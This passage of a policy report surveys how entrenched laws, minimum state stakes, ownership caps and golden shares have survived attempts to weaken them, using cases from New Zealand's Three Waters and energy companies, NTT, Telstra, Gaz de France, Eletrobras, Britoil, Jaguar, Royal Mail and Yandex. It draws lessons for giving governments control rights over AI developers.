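In 2022 New Zealand's Labour government was moving water services from local councils to four large public bodies, a reform known as Three Waters. Many people feared that a later government would sell the services. The cabinet agreed to entrench public ownership, and the responsible minister, Nanaia Mahuta, asked the other parties to support a 75% threshold for changing it, the same level that protects the core of the country's electoral law. The opposition parties National and ACT objected, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Three Waters bill passes Parliament*.

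In late November Eugenie Sage, a Green member of Parliament, proposed a 60% threshold instead. Her amendment protected clause 116 of the Water Services Entities Bill, the public ownership clause, so that a future Parliament could allow privatisation only with the votes of 60% of its members or a majority in a referendum (The Spinoff, *National blast as 'undemocratic' entrenched provision in three waters bill*, 2022). Labour and the Greens passed the amendment under urgency, against legal advice that the subject did not meet the constitutional bar for entrenchment.

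According to an NZ Herald article, Labour and the Greens chose the 60% threshold because it was roughly their share of the votes, and they would have set it higher if they could. If a majority may set whatever threshold it can reach, a policy's protection depends on the size of the governing coalition rather than the policy's importance.

Public law academics published an open letter against the clause entrenching public ownership of water. By convention, New Zealand's Parliament entrenches only the central rules of its electoral system, because a governing party could otherwise rewrite them to stay in power. Public ownership of water is an ordinary political question. The New Zealand Law Society's *NZLS statement on the Water Services Entities Bill* called the clause undemocratic because it bound future governments on a contestable policy. It also complained that a late amendment under urgency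 had left no room for public consultation. ACT's *Three Waters entrenchment on dangerous constitutional ground* warned that courts would have to choose between the rules of different Parliaments.

The government defended the clause by saying that it covered only privatisation, not the whole bill, and that its 60% threshold was lower than the usual constitutional one. Sage denied that it would set a precedent or that anyone had acted covertly, since the Greens had long wanted such a provision and had voted against the use of urgency. But even a narrow clause can set a precedent, because if Parliament may entrench public ownership of water, a different majority may entrench a tax rate or a labour law.

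Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern first referred the matter to a cross-party committee. Within days Chris Hipkins, the leader of the House, said the clause "was a mistake" and the government would send the bill back to have it removed (Scoop, *Government To Remove Entrenchment From Three Waters Legislation*). He still thought it right to protect the assets from sale, but said the government was uncomfortable with the wider effects (Waatea News, *Three waters entrenchment down the drain*, 2022). The Greens then withdrew their support, and the bill passed on 8 December with only Labour's votes (RNZ, *Greens pull Three Waters support, citing lack of protection against privatisation*, 2022).

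Lawyers and political opponents defeated the clause in about two weeks, without a court ruling, by appealing to a convention that has no legal force. The NZ Herald reported that the government said it would instead ask National and ACT for letters committing them to public ownership, a retreat from almost the strongest legal form to the weakest.

The clause might not have held anyway. The NZ Herald pointed out that a later Parliament could repeal the entrenchment itself by a bare majority if its members were willing to break a constitutional taboo. Posner and Vermeule's self-protecting clause is meant to prevent this kind of two-step repeal. The next government did not try to sell the water bodies. It had a manifesto promise to abolish the reform, and in 2024 Parliament repealed the whole act through the New Zealand Government's *Water Services Acts Repeal Bill* (2024). The 60% clause might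 have delayed ministers by forcing them to find more votes or openly override it, but a rule about who owns an institution is of little use when the legislature can abolish the institution.

The Law Society has since proposed, in its *Review of Standing Orders 2023* (2023), that Parliament allow entrenchment only for a necessary constitutional purpose. A government veto over an AI company would probably fail that test. Supporters might reply that control of very powerful AI affects who governs, just as electoral law does. That would be a serious argument for entrenching a veto over, say, the use of AI to seize political power, but it would not easily justify entrenching a minimum stake or a ban on foreign buyers.

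### Binding governments through contracts and property

A legislature that cannot pass an unrepealable law can still make a policy hard to reverse. In *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* (2011), law professor Serkin surveyed how American local governments do this by signing long contracts, giving away property, taking on debt and making physical changes. In *Entrenching Environmentalism*, he examined a town that gives a private conservation group permanent rights over the town's own land to keep it undeveloped. This has nearly the same effect as an unrepealable zoning law, which the town has no power to pass.

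A later government can usually get out of an earlier government's commitment, but it has to pay. It can break a contract, since courts seldom order a government to perform and normally award damages instead, often less than a private party would owe. It can also take property back by eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public use with compensation. In 1795 Vermont gave a company the right to run a toll bridge over the West River. More than 40 years later the town of Brattleboro wanted a free road there, and the Supreme Court allowed the public to take over the bridge for payment.

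The leading federal case on contracts arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of thrifts, which took deposits and lent for housing, had failed, and the federal insurer did not have the money to repay their depositors. So regulators persuaded healthy thrifts to take over the failed ones by letting the buyers record the gap between a failed thrift's debts and its assets as "goodwill" and count it toward the capital reserve that regulations required.

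The accounting let the buyer of a failed thrift report profits it had not earned. Suppose the thrift owed $100 million and its loans were worth $90 million. The buyer recorded the $10 million difference as goodwill and could write it off over as long as 40 years, at $250,000 a year. It could also book the loans' expected $10 million recovery in value over about seven years, at roughly $1.4 million a year. In each of those seven years, it would therefore report a profit of almost $1.2 million from these two entries.

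Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left some of the buyers short of their capital requirements. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts that sued. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The Court did not exempt the thrifts from the new law, and they had not asked it to. Justice Souter read the contracts as insurance, under which the government agreed to bear the cost of a change in the law but did not promise to leave the law unchanged.

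Seven justices found the government liable but gave their reasons in three opinions, according to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, so Souter's reasoning carries less weight than the result. About 122 related cases were filed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Even after *Winstar*, courts will not read a contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, unless it does so in unmistakable terms.

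*Winstar* protected companies from a government that changed its mind, but it would not protect the public if a government waived a company's promise. It could even make a weak control right harder to strengthen. Suppose the US government agreed with a developer that the government's veto would cover only foreign sales, and promised to compensate the company for any extension. If Congress later extended the veto to the release of dangerous models, the law would be valid, but the developer could claim damages. If the company were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the potential damages might be enough to deter Congress from passing the law.

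A government could guard against waivers by transferring its golden share to an independent trust whose trustees had a legal duty to refuse certain transactions. Ministers could then no longer trade the veto away, although the legislature could take the share back. In the United States, the executive would need authority from Congress to make the transfer, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. The trust's designers would also have to choose who would hold it accountable for its decisions.

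Serkin's physical category may matter most for AI. A city that wants to prevent later governments from preserving its old buildings can let developers demolish them. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse. If a minister waives a veto over publication and the weights are released, it no longer matters for that model whether the veto was set out in statute or in a policy undertaking.

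### Emptying a statute without repealing it

Posner and Vermeule's example of a ban on bicycles in a park also shows how a legislature or an official can defeat a law without repealing it. An official can order police to concentrate on litter and ignore cyclists. The legislature can cut taxes for anyone fined for cycling, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule think courts can recognise such evasions, as they do in tax cases. That may be true when someone has the right to bring the case, but many control rights concern only the government and a company, both of which are content with the evasion.

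The simplest way to undo a statutory control right is not to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed an act that would ban the video app TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the act two days before the deadline. On 20 January President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he then extended the pause several times while the app kept operating. The act was recent and specific, and both parties had supported it, but it did not bind a president who preferred to negotiate.

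Exemptions are easier to defend in court because the statute permits them. Legislators have good reason to include them, since nobody can foresee every case. But a minister who may exempt a transaction "in the national interest" can approve nearly anything, and a minister who may define the statute's terms can do the same less visibly. For example, if a veto applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, the minister could raise that threshold and free every model below the new figure from the veto. The legislature can limit this by setting the threshold in the statute, but the figure will soon be out of date. A compromise is to let the minister lower the threshold but require a legislative vote to raise it.

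A legislature can also leave a right in place and withhold the money needed to use it. Federal law allows people who have lost the right to own guns to apply to have it restored. From 1992, Congress's annual spending acts barred the federal firearms agency from using money to process individuals' applications. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that applicants could not ask a court to decide in the agency's place. The right to apply remained in the statute but had almost no practical value for decades.

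A government with a control right over an AI developer would need staff who could understand a proposed transaction or a safety evaluation before the deadline. An understaffed ministry would delay harmless deals if they had to wait for its answer, as at Rolls-Royce, and the company would press for exemptions. If silence counted as consent, the ministry would let dangerous deals through unexamined.

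## Minimum stakes and ownership caps fixed by statute: how they held

New Zealand, Japan, Australia, France and Brazil have put minimum stakes or ownership caps into ordinary statutes. Some of these rules have lasted for decades, but France lowered one after little more than two years.

### New Zealand's 51% rule and Air New Zealand

In 2011 the New Zealand government planned to sell minority stakes in four state energy companies and part of its stake in Air New Zealand. It hoped to free up NZ$5–7 billion for schools, hospitals and other public assets, according to the ministerial speech *A mixed ownership model for state assets* (Scoop, 2012).

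Parliament passed the law for the energy companies in June 2012, by 61 votes to 60. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance (Mixed Ownership Model) Amendment Act 2012* (2012) bars ministers from selling shares, or letting a company issue them, if that would leave the state with less than 51% of any class of shares or voting securities. Because the test applies to each class, a company cannot get around it with high-vote shares. If a company issues too many shares anyway, the excess is void. Nobody except the state may hold more than 10% of a class. Holders who exceed that limit lose the votes and dividends on the excess, and have 60 days from learning of the breach to end it.

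The 51% rule protects the state's share of a company but not the company's assets, so it would not stop the company from selling its largest power station. It also means the government must help pay for any share issue by a company in which the state's stake is already at the minimum.

Most of the public pressure was against selling any shares. In a non-binding referendum that closed in December 2013, about two-thirds of voters opposed the sales. By then the government had sold almost half of two of the four companies, and it sold almost half of another in 2014. The fourth, the coal miner Solid Energy, collapsed before any sale. The limits are still in New Zealand's *Public Finance Act 1989*, and the prime minister's department (DPMC) restates them in its guidance for ministers, *General principles*. No government has tried to repeal them, so nobody knows how well they would withstand an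 attempt.

Air New Zealand is a useful comparison because no statute sets a minimum for the state's stake in it. The government took about 82% of the airline in a rescue that began in 2001. It sold 20% in 2013, leaving it with about 53%, and bought enough shares to keep 51% when the airline raised new equity in 2022. Both main parties have kept the majority as a matter of policy, one about ten years older than the energy companies' statute.

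The law treats the two cases differently mainly because of how they started. New Zealand Gazette's *Government Policy Announcements* described the plan in 2011 as extending the airline's existing ownership model to the energy companies. But the energy companies came under the State-Owned Enterprises Act, so the government needed legislation before it could sell any shares in them, as the finance minister, Bill English, announced that December. New Zealand Parliament's *Mixed Ownership Model Bill* (2012) removed all four from that act and applied the new limits instead. The airline had never come under the State-Owned Enterprises Act, and the 2012 legislation mentions Air New Zealand only for income tax.

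Both the statute and the policy have held, but in neither case did a government want to go below 51%. The legal difference would matter only to a government that wanted to, which could sell its majority in the airline by a cabinet decision but would have to take a bill through Parliament to sell its majority in an energy company.

### The campaign to repeal Japan's NTT law

Japan's minimum stake in NTT, the former telephone monopoly, faced a serious repeal attempt. The *Act on Nippon Telegraph and Telephone Corporation, etc* (1984, Japanese Law Translation) requires the government to hold at least one-third of NTT's shares at all times. The government may sell shares above that minimum, but only as many as the Diet, Japan's parliament, authorises in the year's budget.

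The official English translation of the act gives the government's minimum stake in NTT as "more than one-third", but the Japanese text means "one-third or more". Major resolutions at a Japanese company need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a holder of exactly one-third cannot block one if every other shareholder votes for it. In practice some shareholders always fail to vote, which gives a one-third holder more than one-third of the votes cast. The act also makes mergers and changes to NTT's articles ineffective without the communications minister's approval.

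The act also keeps foreign investors' combined votes below one-third, and NTT must refuse to register shares that would break this limit. The Diet relaxed the cap twice, replacing a complete ban on foreign shareholders with a limit of one-fifth in 1992 and raising that limit to one-third in 2001.

In 2023 politicians in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party considered selling the government's stake in NTT, then worth about 5 trillion yen, to help pay for defence. A party project team then proposed abolishing the NTT law. In April 2024 the Diet passed a first set of changes, which ended NTT's duty to disclose its research and allowed foreigners, previously barred from the board, to hold less than a third of its seats. The amending law also directed the government to study abolition and to submit a bill as early as 2025, according to The Japan Times' *NTT law revised to increase competitiveness*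 (2024).

Three rival carriers, including KDDI, opposed abolishing the NTT law because they feared this would harm fair competition. They had reason to worry, because NTT inherited the state monopoly's network. The network has about 11.9 million poles and 600,000 kilometres of ducts, according to a presentation by a communications ministry official (飯村 [Iimura], 2025, *電気通信事業法及びNTT法の一部を改正する法律について*). In October 2024, a committee of the ministry's advisory council supported keeping the cap on foreign ownership, although NTT wanted it revised (Jiji Press, *Panel Calls for Maintaining NTT Law's Foreign Capital Rule*). In November it endorsed the minimum state stake of one-third (Jiji Press, *Panel Defers Decision on Scrapping NTT Law*). By then even NTT's president had said that Japan could not abolish the law for the time being.

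The Information and Communications Council's final report, *市場環境の変化に対応した通信政策の在り方 最終報告書* (2024), warned that abolishing rules without replacing them at the same time could leave a gap that harmed the public and other companies. This principle made outright repeal less likely, because anyone who wanted it also had to design a new system for rural service, competition and security.

The ministry announced in January 2025 that it would keep the NTT law and the government's duty to hold shares (Jiji Press' *Japan to Keep NTT Law Alive*). The government held 33.33% in March 2025, according to Iimura, so it could not sell any more shares without a change in the law. The Diet's 2025 amending act did not change the minimum, and in mid-2026 the ministry was still approving restructurings under the NTT law (Telecompaper's *Japan approves NTT West group restructuring*).

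The campaign lasted about 18 months and failed, although the LDP led the government throughout. It is hard to say how much the statute contributed to the failure. It gave NTT's rivals a public procedure for objecting, with hearings and published reports, which they would not have had if a minister could have sold the shares quietly. But the ruling coalition also lost its lower house majority in October 2024, a month before the committee's final report, and a stronger government might have pushed repeal through.

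The Diet did weaken other parts of the law. Under the 2024 changes, NTT no longer needs the minister's approval to distribute profits or appoint directors, though it must report the appointments afterwards. The 2025 act added a control by requiring NTT's regional companies to get approval to transfer their poles and ducts. A government's control over particular decisions can therefore grow or shrink while its stake stays the same, and for AI safety those decisions may matter more than the size of the stake.

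In June 2026 Japan's Diet set another statutory minimum, requiring Japan Post Holdings, in which the state is a large shareholder, to keep more than a third of both its bank and its insurer for the foreseeable future. The previous law had required it to sell both stakes as early as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Postal Privatization Revision Clears Diet*. Legislatures can evidently reverse a statutory commitment to privatise as readily as one to keep shares.

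### Minimum stakes and caps that legislatures lowered

Australia's government wanted to sell Telstra, the national telephone company, but needed the Senate's approval for each stage. A 1996 law let it sell one-third and required it to keep the rest. In 1998 the Senate rejected a bill to sell the whole company. In 1999 it agreed to lower the minimum government stake to 50.1%, but it rejected a full sale again in 2003 and 2004.

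The governing coalition then won a Senate majority, which took effect in July 2005. Parliament repealed the minimum that September, about a week after the bills reached the Senate. Even with this majority, the government needed the votes of its junior partner, the rural-based National Party, and secured them by agreeing to a package of about A$3.1 billion, mostly for rural telecommunications. The government sold most of its remaining shares in 2006.

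The statutory minimum stake in Telstra delayed the full sale by more than seven years, but only because the Australian government did not control the upper house. New Zealand has no upper house, so a similar rule there would probably not have lasted as long. Australia's Parliament kept a separate limit on foreign ownership of Telstra's private shares, 35% in total and 5% for any one foreign investor, even after it allowed the state to sell its whole stake.

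Foreign ownership caps also proved more durable at the airline Qantas. The Qantas Sale Act of 1992 requires the company's constitution to limit foreign ownership. Before 2014 foreigners could own up to 49% in total, any one foreign investor 25%, and foreign airlines together 35%. After Qantas reported a heavy loss, the government introduced a bill in March 2014 to remove all these limits. The airline had long complained that the limits made raising money harder for it than for Virgin Australia, whose main owners were foreign airlines. The Labor opposition would not accept majority foreign ownership but agreed to drop the two lower limits. Parliament passed that compromise in July, and the 49% cap remains.

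France lowered its minimum stake in Gaz de France much sooner. A law of August 2004 turned Gaz de France and the electricity company EDF into companies with share capital and required the state to keep more than 70% of each. Nicolas Sarkozy, then the finance minister, had promised that the state would not privatise them.

In February 2006, amid reports that the Italian company Enel might bid for the French utility Suez, the French prime minister announced that Gaz de France would merge with Suez. The merger would take the state's stake in Gaz de France well below the statutory minimum of 70%. Opposition deputies tabled more than 100,000 amendments, but the government had a majority, and in December 2006 parliament lowered the minimum to more than one-third. The Constitutional Council upheld the change on condition that the privatisation did not take effect before July 2007. The companies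 merged in July 2008.

Parliament continued to loosen the rule. In 2014 it let the state meet the threshold with votes instead of shares, and fall below it temporarily if it recovered within two years. The state could then use the double voting rights created by the Florange law to sell some shares and keep a third of the votes. In 2019 parliament replaced the minimum with a duty to hold at least one share in the merged company, by then called Engie, and to keep a golden share. The requirement had fallen from more than 70% to a single share in 15 years, but the state still held nearly a quarter of the company in 2024.

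At EDF, by contrast, the rule became stricter. The state bought out the minority shareholders by June 2023, and a law of April 2024 then required it to own the whole company. Philippe Brun, a Socialist deputy, had proposed the law to prevent any government from splitting EDF up. The government opposed the original bill but had no majority in the National Assembly, and the law passed. An opposition that can assemble a majority can thus use a statute to limit the government, which it could not do with a policy undertaking.

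### A voting cap that restrains the state

Brazil's Congress provided for the privatisation of Eletrobras, the country's largest electricity company, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 14.182, de 12 de julho de 2021* (2021). The law barred any shareholder or group of shareholders from voting more than 10% of the company's voting shares, according to Eletrobras' *Settlement Agreement*, and this limit also applied to the government.

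After the sale, the federal government still held about 42% of the ordinary shares. If no other investor exceeded the limit, the government could cast 10 votes for every 100 ordinary shares and the other investors 58, which gave it just under 15% of the total vote. It also had a golden share, created by the same law, that let it veto any change to the cap in the company's bylaws, although the cap restricted the government's own votes.

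President Lula, who had opposed the privatisation, took office in 2023. His coalition lacked a dependable majority in Congress to repeal the cap, which is probably why he instead asked the Supreme Federal Court to give the state votes in proportion to its shares. The executive argued that the cap was disproportionate and left public assets poorly protected, according to Canal Solar (2026). The court sent the parties to mediation.

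Brazil's government and Eletrobras agreed to keep the 10% voting cap, but the government would appoint three directors to a board enlarged from nine members to ten (GAPP's *Brazil, Eletrobras reach deal over voting power, nuclear plant*). The deal also gave the government more say on the fiscal council, which monitors the company's accounts, and provided R$2.4 billion for the nuclear company Eletronuclear, according to Correio Braziliense's *União com mais assentos na Eletrobras* (2025). In STF (2025), the reporting judge supported approving the settlement and conditionally ending a 2022 investment agreement between Eletrobras and the state's nuclear holding company. On 11 December 2025, a majority of the court approved the settlement and partly upheld the president's legal action, according to the electricity regulator, ANEEL (2026).

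The cap stayed in force even though the president wanted it removed. The government still doubled its influence over the board, from roughly 15% of the votes to 30% of the seats, without Congress amending the cap. This bargain was more public than a minister's letter because the company's shareholders had to agree and the court had to approve it. A legislature that wants to limit a shareholder's influence should probably write the limit to cover board appointments as well as votes.

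### Parliamentary consent in Norway and Finland

Norway has no statute that sets a minimum state stake in Equinor, the oil company formerly called Statoil. Under the constitution, Norway's parliament, the Storting, decides how state property is used, and in practice the government needs its mandate to reduce the state's holding. In 2001 the Storting agreed to a partial sale that would leave the state with two-thirds of the company. A two-thirds majority is needed to amend a Norwegian company's articles, so the state can change them without any other shareholder's support.

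The merger of Statoil with Norsk Hydro's oil business in 2007 diluted the state's stake to 62.5%. The Storting had approved the merger and wanted the state to return to 67%, so the government bought shares on the market until it reached that level in March 2009. New Zealand's rule would have made part of such a share issue void unless the state contributed enough at the time. The Norwegian arrangement let the state stay below its target for about 18 months without a change in the law, but the government restored its stake only because of a continuing political commitment. Equinor, as Statoil is now called, also buys back its own shares, which would raise the state's percentage if the state sold none, so the state agrees to give up shares in proportion to stay at 67%.

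A Finnish act of 2007 on state shareholdings lets the government trade in shares but requires parliament's approval before the state gives up a majority of the votes in a company. Parliament sets the minimum stake in each company by a separate decision. The state must keep just over half of the airline Finnair, for example, but only about a third of the oil refiner Neste. Parliament can therefore lower the minimum for one company without amending the act that protects the others.

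If a control right over an AI company requires parliament's consent for transactions, legislators do not have to predict every acceptable transaction when they pass the law, and a minister still cannot approve one alone. The protection is weakest when the government has a reliable majority, because it can then expect parliament to agree to its proposals. Norway often has minority governments, so the requirement matters more there than it would in most of Britain's recent parliaments.

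The United States could copy this model only in part. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress could instead forbid the sale of a government stake, or the waiver of a veto, unless a new law approved it. That would be much slower than a vote in the Storting, because each approval would require an act of Congress. A closer equivalent might be Japan's practice of setting each year's maximum share sale in the budget.

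### How long the rules lasted

| Company and rule | Start | Attempts to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand energy companies: 51% minimum, 10% cap | 2012 | None by a government | In force after 14 years |
| Air New Zealand: majority by policy only | 2001–02 | None to go below 51% | Kept for more than 20 years |
| NTT: one-third minimum | 1985 | 2023–25 | In force after 41 years |
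| NTT: foreign cap | 1985 | 1992, 2001, 2023–25 | Relaxed twice, then kept at one-third |
| Telstra: two-thirds minimum | 1996 | 1998–99 | Lowered after less than three years |
| Telstra: 50.1% minimum | 1999 | 2003–05 | Repealed after six years |
| Qantas: foreign caps | 1992 | 2014 | 49% cap kept, two lower limits repealed |
| Gaz de France: minimum above 70% | 2004 | 2006 | Lowered after two years |
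| Gaz de France, later Engie: minimum above one-third | 2006 | 2014, 2018–19 | Loosened, then replaced after 12 years |
| EDF: minimum above 70% | 2004 | 2023–24 | Raised to 100% after 20 years |
| Eletrobras: 10% voting cap | 2021 | 2023–25 | In force, but the state gained board seats |
| Equinor: two-thirds by parliamentary mandate | 2001 | 2007 merger | Missed for about 18 months, then restored |
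| Finnish state companies: parliament's consent | 2007 | Floors changed company by company | In force after 19 years |

The caps mostly outlasted the minimum stakes. Telstra is the clearest example, since the same parliament that gave up the state's majority kept the limits on foreign ownership. One likely reason is that repealing a minimum stake lets a government raise money by selling its shares, while repealing a cap raises little or nothing unless the government still has shares to sell. A veto over an AI developer's decisions would resemble a cap in that a government could not sell it on the stock market. But the government could trade the veto for investment or political support, so a veto might be less secure than the comparison suggests.

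Once a government had a majority and a reason to act, the statute delayed it by only a few months. France took about nine months to lower the minimum at Gaz de France, and Australia's repeal in 2005 was faster. A few months may matter with an AI developer, which could train and release a new model in that time. Repeal also had to happen in public, so opponents could demand concessions, as the National Party did over Telstra, or organise against it, as KDDI and the other carriers did in Japan. An AI developer's competitors might similarly defend a statutory veto over that developer, but they would be protecting their own market position and might lose interest in the parts that concern safety.

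The table cannot show how often statutory control rights survive. It covers well-known companies, and four of the entries concern Telstra or Gaz de France, so the entries are not independent. It leaves out laws that a court struck down, such as the parts of Germany's Volkswagen law struck down by the EU's highest court. It also leaves out rules that disappeared with the institutions they protected, as New Zealand's water clause would have. For rules still in force, the table gives only the number of years they have lasted so far.

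The effect of a statute is even harder to separate from the political support that produced it. Legislatures tend to fix a minimum stake in law when many voters care about keeping the company in public ownership, and those voters would also punish a government that broke a promise to do so. A fair test would compare companies that a government was equally keen to sell, some with a statutory minimum and some without. The New Zealand energy companies and Air New Zealand come closest, but no government there has yet wanted to give up its majority in any of them.

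## Golden shares left to ministers or negotiation

The Australian and French governments had to win a vote in parliament before they could sell shares that would take their stake below a set minimum. British ministers needed no vote to give up their golden shares in the oil company Britoil and the carmaker Jaguar. The rights were in the companies' articles of association, and no law obliged ministers to use them.

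### Britoil

The British government privatised Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, in two stages in 1982 and 1985. It kept a golden share to stop unacceptable buyers from taking control of the company. Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, promised that the share would be "the most formidable deterrent", and the opposition quoted those words back to him six years later (Hansard, 1988).

The golden share let the minister call a shareholders' meeting and outvote everyone else once a bidder had made a formal offer for more than half of Britoil's ordinary shares, or controlled that many. It did not stop anyone from buying those shares.

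BP moved to take over Britoil in December 1987. NZPA-Reuter's *B.P. bid rejected* reports that the Treasury intended to use the share to keep any bidder from controlling Britoil's board, even after the takeover panel had cleared BP's £2.27 billion bid. In January Lawson, by then the chancellor, told the Commons that the government would use its powers for as long as that was in the national interest. He was asked for an absolute assurance that he would not let them lapse later, but did not give one (Hansard, 1988).

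BP kept buying, and on 1 February the American company Arco agreed to sell it 24% of Britoil, which took BP to nearly 54%. On 23 February, when BP held about 80%, Lawson announced that the government did not intend to use its golden share as long as BP kept the promises in a 32-paragraph letter.

BP promised to spend £300–325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million for BP and Britoil together in 1988. It would manage its British oil production from Glasgow, and the takeover would not reduce its total workforce in Glasgow and Aberdeen. The government would also have a say in choosing Britoil's new chairman and most of its non-executive directors. Alex Salmond, a Scottish nationalist MP, objected that the two companies had spent more on exploration in 1985. Lawson replied that the oil price had collapsed since then.

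Poor drafting, the alleged reason for the share's failure, explains little of it. Lawson told MPs that if BP broke its word, the government could still use the share to dismiss Britoil's entire board and appoint another. BP would then have owned most of a company it could not run. John Smith, for the opposition, said BP had correctly judged that ministers would not stand by their assurances. This illustrates the time-consistency problem, because the government gave up nothing by making the threat in 1982, but carrying it out in 1988 would have meant a long fight with Britain's largest company.

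The share also brought the government benefits that had little to do with its stated purpose. In January Lawson had said the location of Britoil's headquarters was a matter for its board. Six weeks later he presented BP's plans for Glasgow as one of the benefits of the share.

The government gave up its golden share in Britoil in July 1990. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, told the Commons that BP had kept its promises. BP had raised its estimate of the reserves in Britoil's producing fields by 24.5%, against a promised 5%, and planned 87 wells that year. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, complained that BP was counting wells on land it had sold, and Morrison confirmed that another company, Oryx, would account for ten of the wells. Dobson added that the Commons Energy Committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and had doubted that BP was acting in the spirit of its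 promises on jobs. According to Hansard (1990), the promises covered only the period up to 1990, and Morrison was judging that year's drilling and spending in July, partly on BP's plans.

Lawson pledged in 1982 to inform Parliament before the government redeemed the share. The pledge gave MPs a chance to complain but no vote. Morrison informed Parliament on a Friday, when many Scottish MPs were in their constituencies.

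### Jaguar

The golden share in Jaguar had a more modest purpose. According to Hansard (1986), the government issued it when it privatised Jaguar in August 1984, to protect a 15% limit on any one shareholding during the company's "formative years", and it would lapse on 31 December 1990. Ministers distinguished shares like this from those that kept defence companies in British hands. A government letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive contains the same distinction for another company, Amersham, with the conclusion that ministers should redeem a temporary share sooner rather than later.

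In the autumn of 1989, Ford and General Motors were both building stakes in Jaguar. On 31 October Nicholas Ridley, the trade and industry secretary, announced that he would agree to remove the 15% limit if shareholders approved this by a 75% majority. Jaguar's chairman, Sir John Egan, had learned of the decision that morning. Within days Ford agreed to buy the company for $2.38 billion. *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (Prokesch, 1989) reports that Egan had preferred a deal with General Motors, which wanted a large stake but not a takeover.

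Ridley asked for nothing in return for the waiver, and the government received nothing. In the debate recorded in Hansard (1989), Bryan Gould, for the opposition, asked why Ridley had not used the share to get assurances from the bidders before waiving it. Ridley answered that the board should protect the company's interests, that the share would expire in 14 months anyway, and that it had never given the government control over factories or research. Lawson's share had not given him control over BP's offices either, but he had still bargained over them. Two ministers in the same government therefore took opposite views of a golden share's purpose within 20 months.

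An expiry date weakens a minister's position because a bidder can wait. But Ford was competing with General Motors and might have made concessions to avoid waiting over a year, so Ridley could probably have got some assurances if he had wanted them. His stronger argument was that uncertainty about the share was distorting everyone's decisions. Jaguar had also had five years of protection by then, and it needed a partner with money. The waiver was therefore a reasonable end to a temporary right, but it would be a poor precedent for a safety veto, whose purpose remains after the company matures.

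### Royal Mail

In May 2024 the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský's EP Group agreed to buy Royal Mail's parent company for about £3.6 billion. The government began reviewing the deal under its national security law in August and negotiated terms with EP during the review. A minister told Parliament that the government wanted to make Royal Mail financially sustainable and to protect its customers, workers and brand (Hansard, 2024).

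EP had already offered some undertakings. According to Royal Mail's *IDS acquisition update* (2024), the negotiations added a golden share and tighter financial safeguards. They also extended the promises about universal postal service and the Royal Mail name, which had been due to end after five years and now last as long as EP owns Royal Mail.

Under EP Group's *Deed of Undertaking* (2024), Royal Mail needs the minister's consent to move its headquarters or tax residence out of the United Kingdom, or to change the terms of the golden share. The share carries no veto over major changes of ownership, although the BBC's *Royal Mail takeover by Czech billionaire approved* reported that the government would have to approve them. EP separately promised to keep control for three years. After that it can sell Royal Mail if it notifies the minister before signing. If it sells within five years of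 the takeover, the buyer must take on the deed for the rest of that period.

The minister told Parliament that the golden share in Royal Mail would remain "in perpetuity". It survives a change of owner, but any later minister can redeem it at any time by writing to the company. Royal Mail can also redeem it if a new British tax treats the company unfairly compared with its competitors and does it material harm. Royal Mail's own board decides whether this test is met, though it must act reasonably and take independent advice. If the test is met, the company can also move its headquarters or tax residence without the government's consent, even though that is when it would most want to move.

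The deed's financial terms are stricter. For five years, with some exceptions, EP may take money out of Royal Mail only if Royal Mail's net debt is at most twice its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. First- and second-class deliveries must also be at least as punctual as in 2023–24. Royal Mail missed its official targets that year, so it could meet this condition and still miss them.

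Only the minister can enforce the deed. He can ask a court to order EP to comply, and EP has given up the right to argue that damages would be enough. He can also require EP to pay for an independent monitor from a large accountancy firm. The postal unions cannot sue under the deed, although several of its promises concern them.

The share was issued in June 2025, and Royal Mail has not publicly sought to move abroad since, so nobody has tested the veto. The main problem has been the service. The regulator, Ofcom, fined Royal Mail £21 million in October 2025 for late deliveries. In March 2026 Křetínský told MPs that he could not promise to restore the service unless the universal service rules changed, according to iDNES.cz's *Royal Mail má budoucnost*. In November the Communication Workers Union told the business secretary that it did not believe the owners were keeping their agreements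 with the government and the union. The owners disputed this, and the business secretary asked both sides to put their views in writing, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *UPDATE ON GOVERNMENT MEETING ON ROYAL MAIL* (2026).

Almost two years after EP signed, the government was still establishing whether EP had kept its promises. A minister in this position also has a reason not to press too hard, because he needs the owner's cooperation and money to improve the service. The same could happen if an AI developer supplied models to the government responsible for enforcing its promises.

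### Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's largest search engine. Until 2024 its parent was a Dutch company, and about 85% of the shares traded on Nasdaq. In 2009 Yandex issued a golden share to Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, for €1. The share let Sberbank block anyone from acquiring 25% or more of Yandex, and block a sale of its main Russian business. This gave the Russian government an indirect veto over Yandex's ownership without any law about the company.

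In the summer of 2019 Anton Gorelkin, a member of Russia's parliament from the ruling party, introduced a bill to limit foreigners to 20% of any internet company that a special commission considered a significant source of information. If a company broke the limit, its foreign owners could cast only 20% of the votes and it could not sell advertising. The law would have taken effect on 1 January 2020, giving foreign investors about five months to sell most of what they owned.

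The communications minister, Konstantin Noskov, opposed the bill and called Yandex a national treasure, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares Drop on Draft Foreign Ownership Law* (2019). The communications regulator supported the bill. Sources told the newspaper Vedomosti that Gorelkin had introduced it at the request of President Putin's staff, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmakers' talk of limiting foreign ownership in tech companies* (2019).

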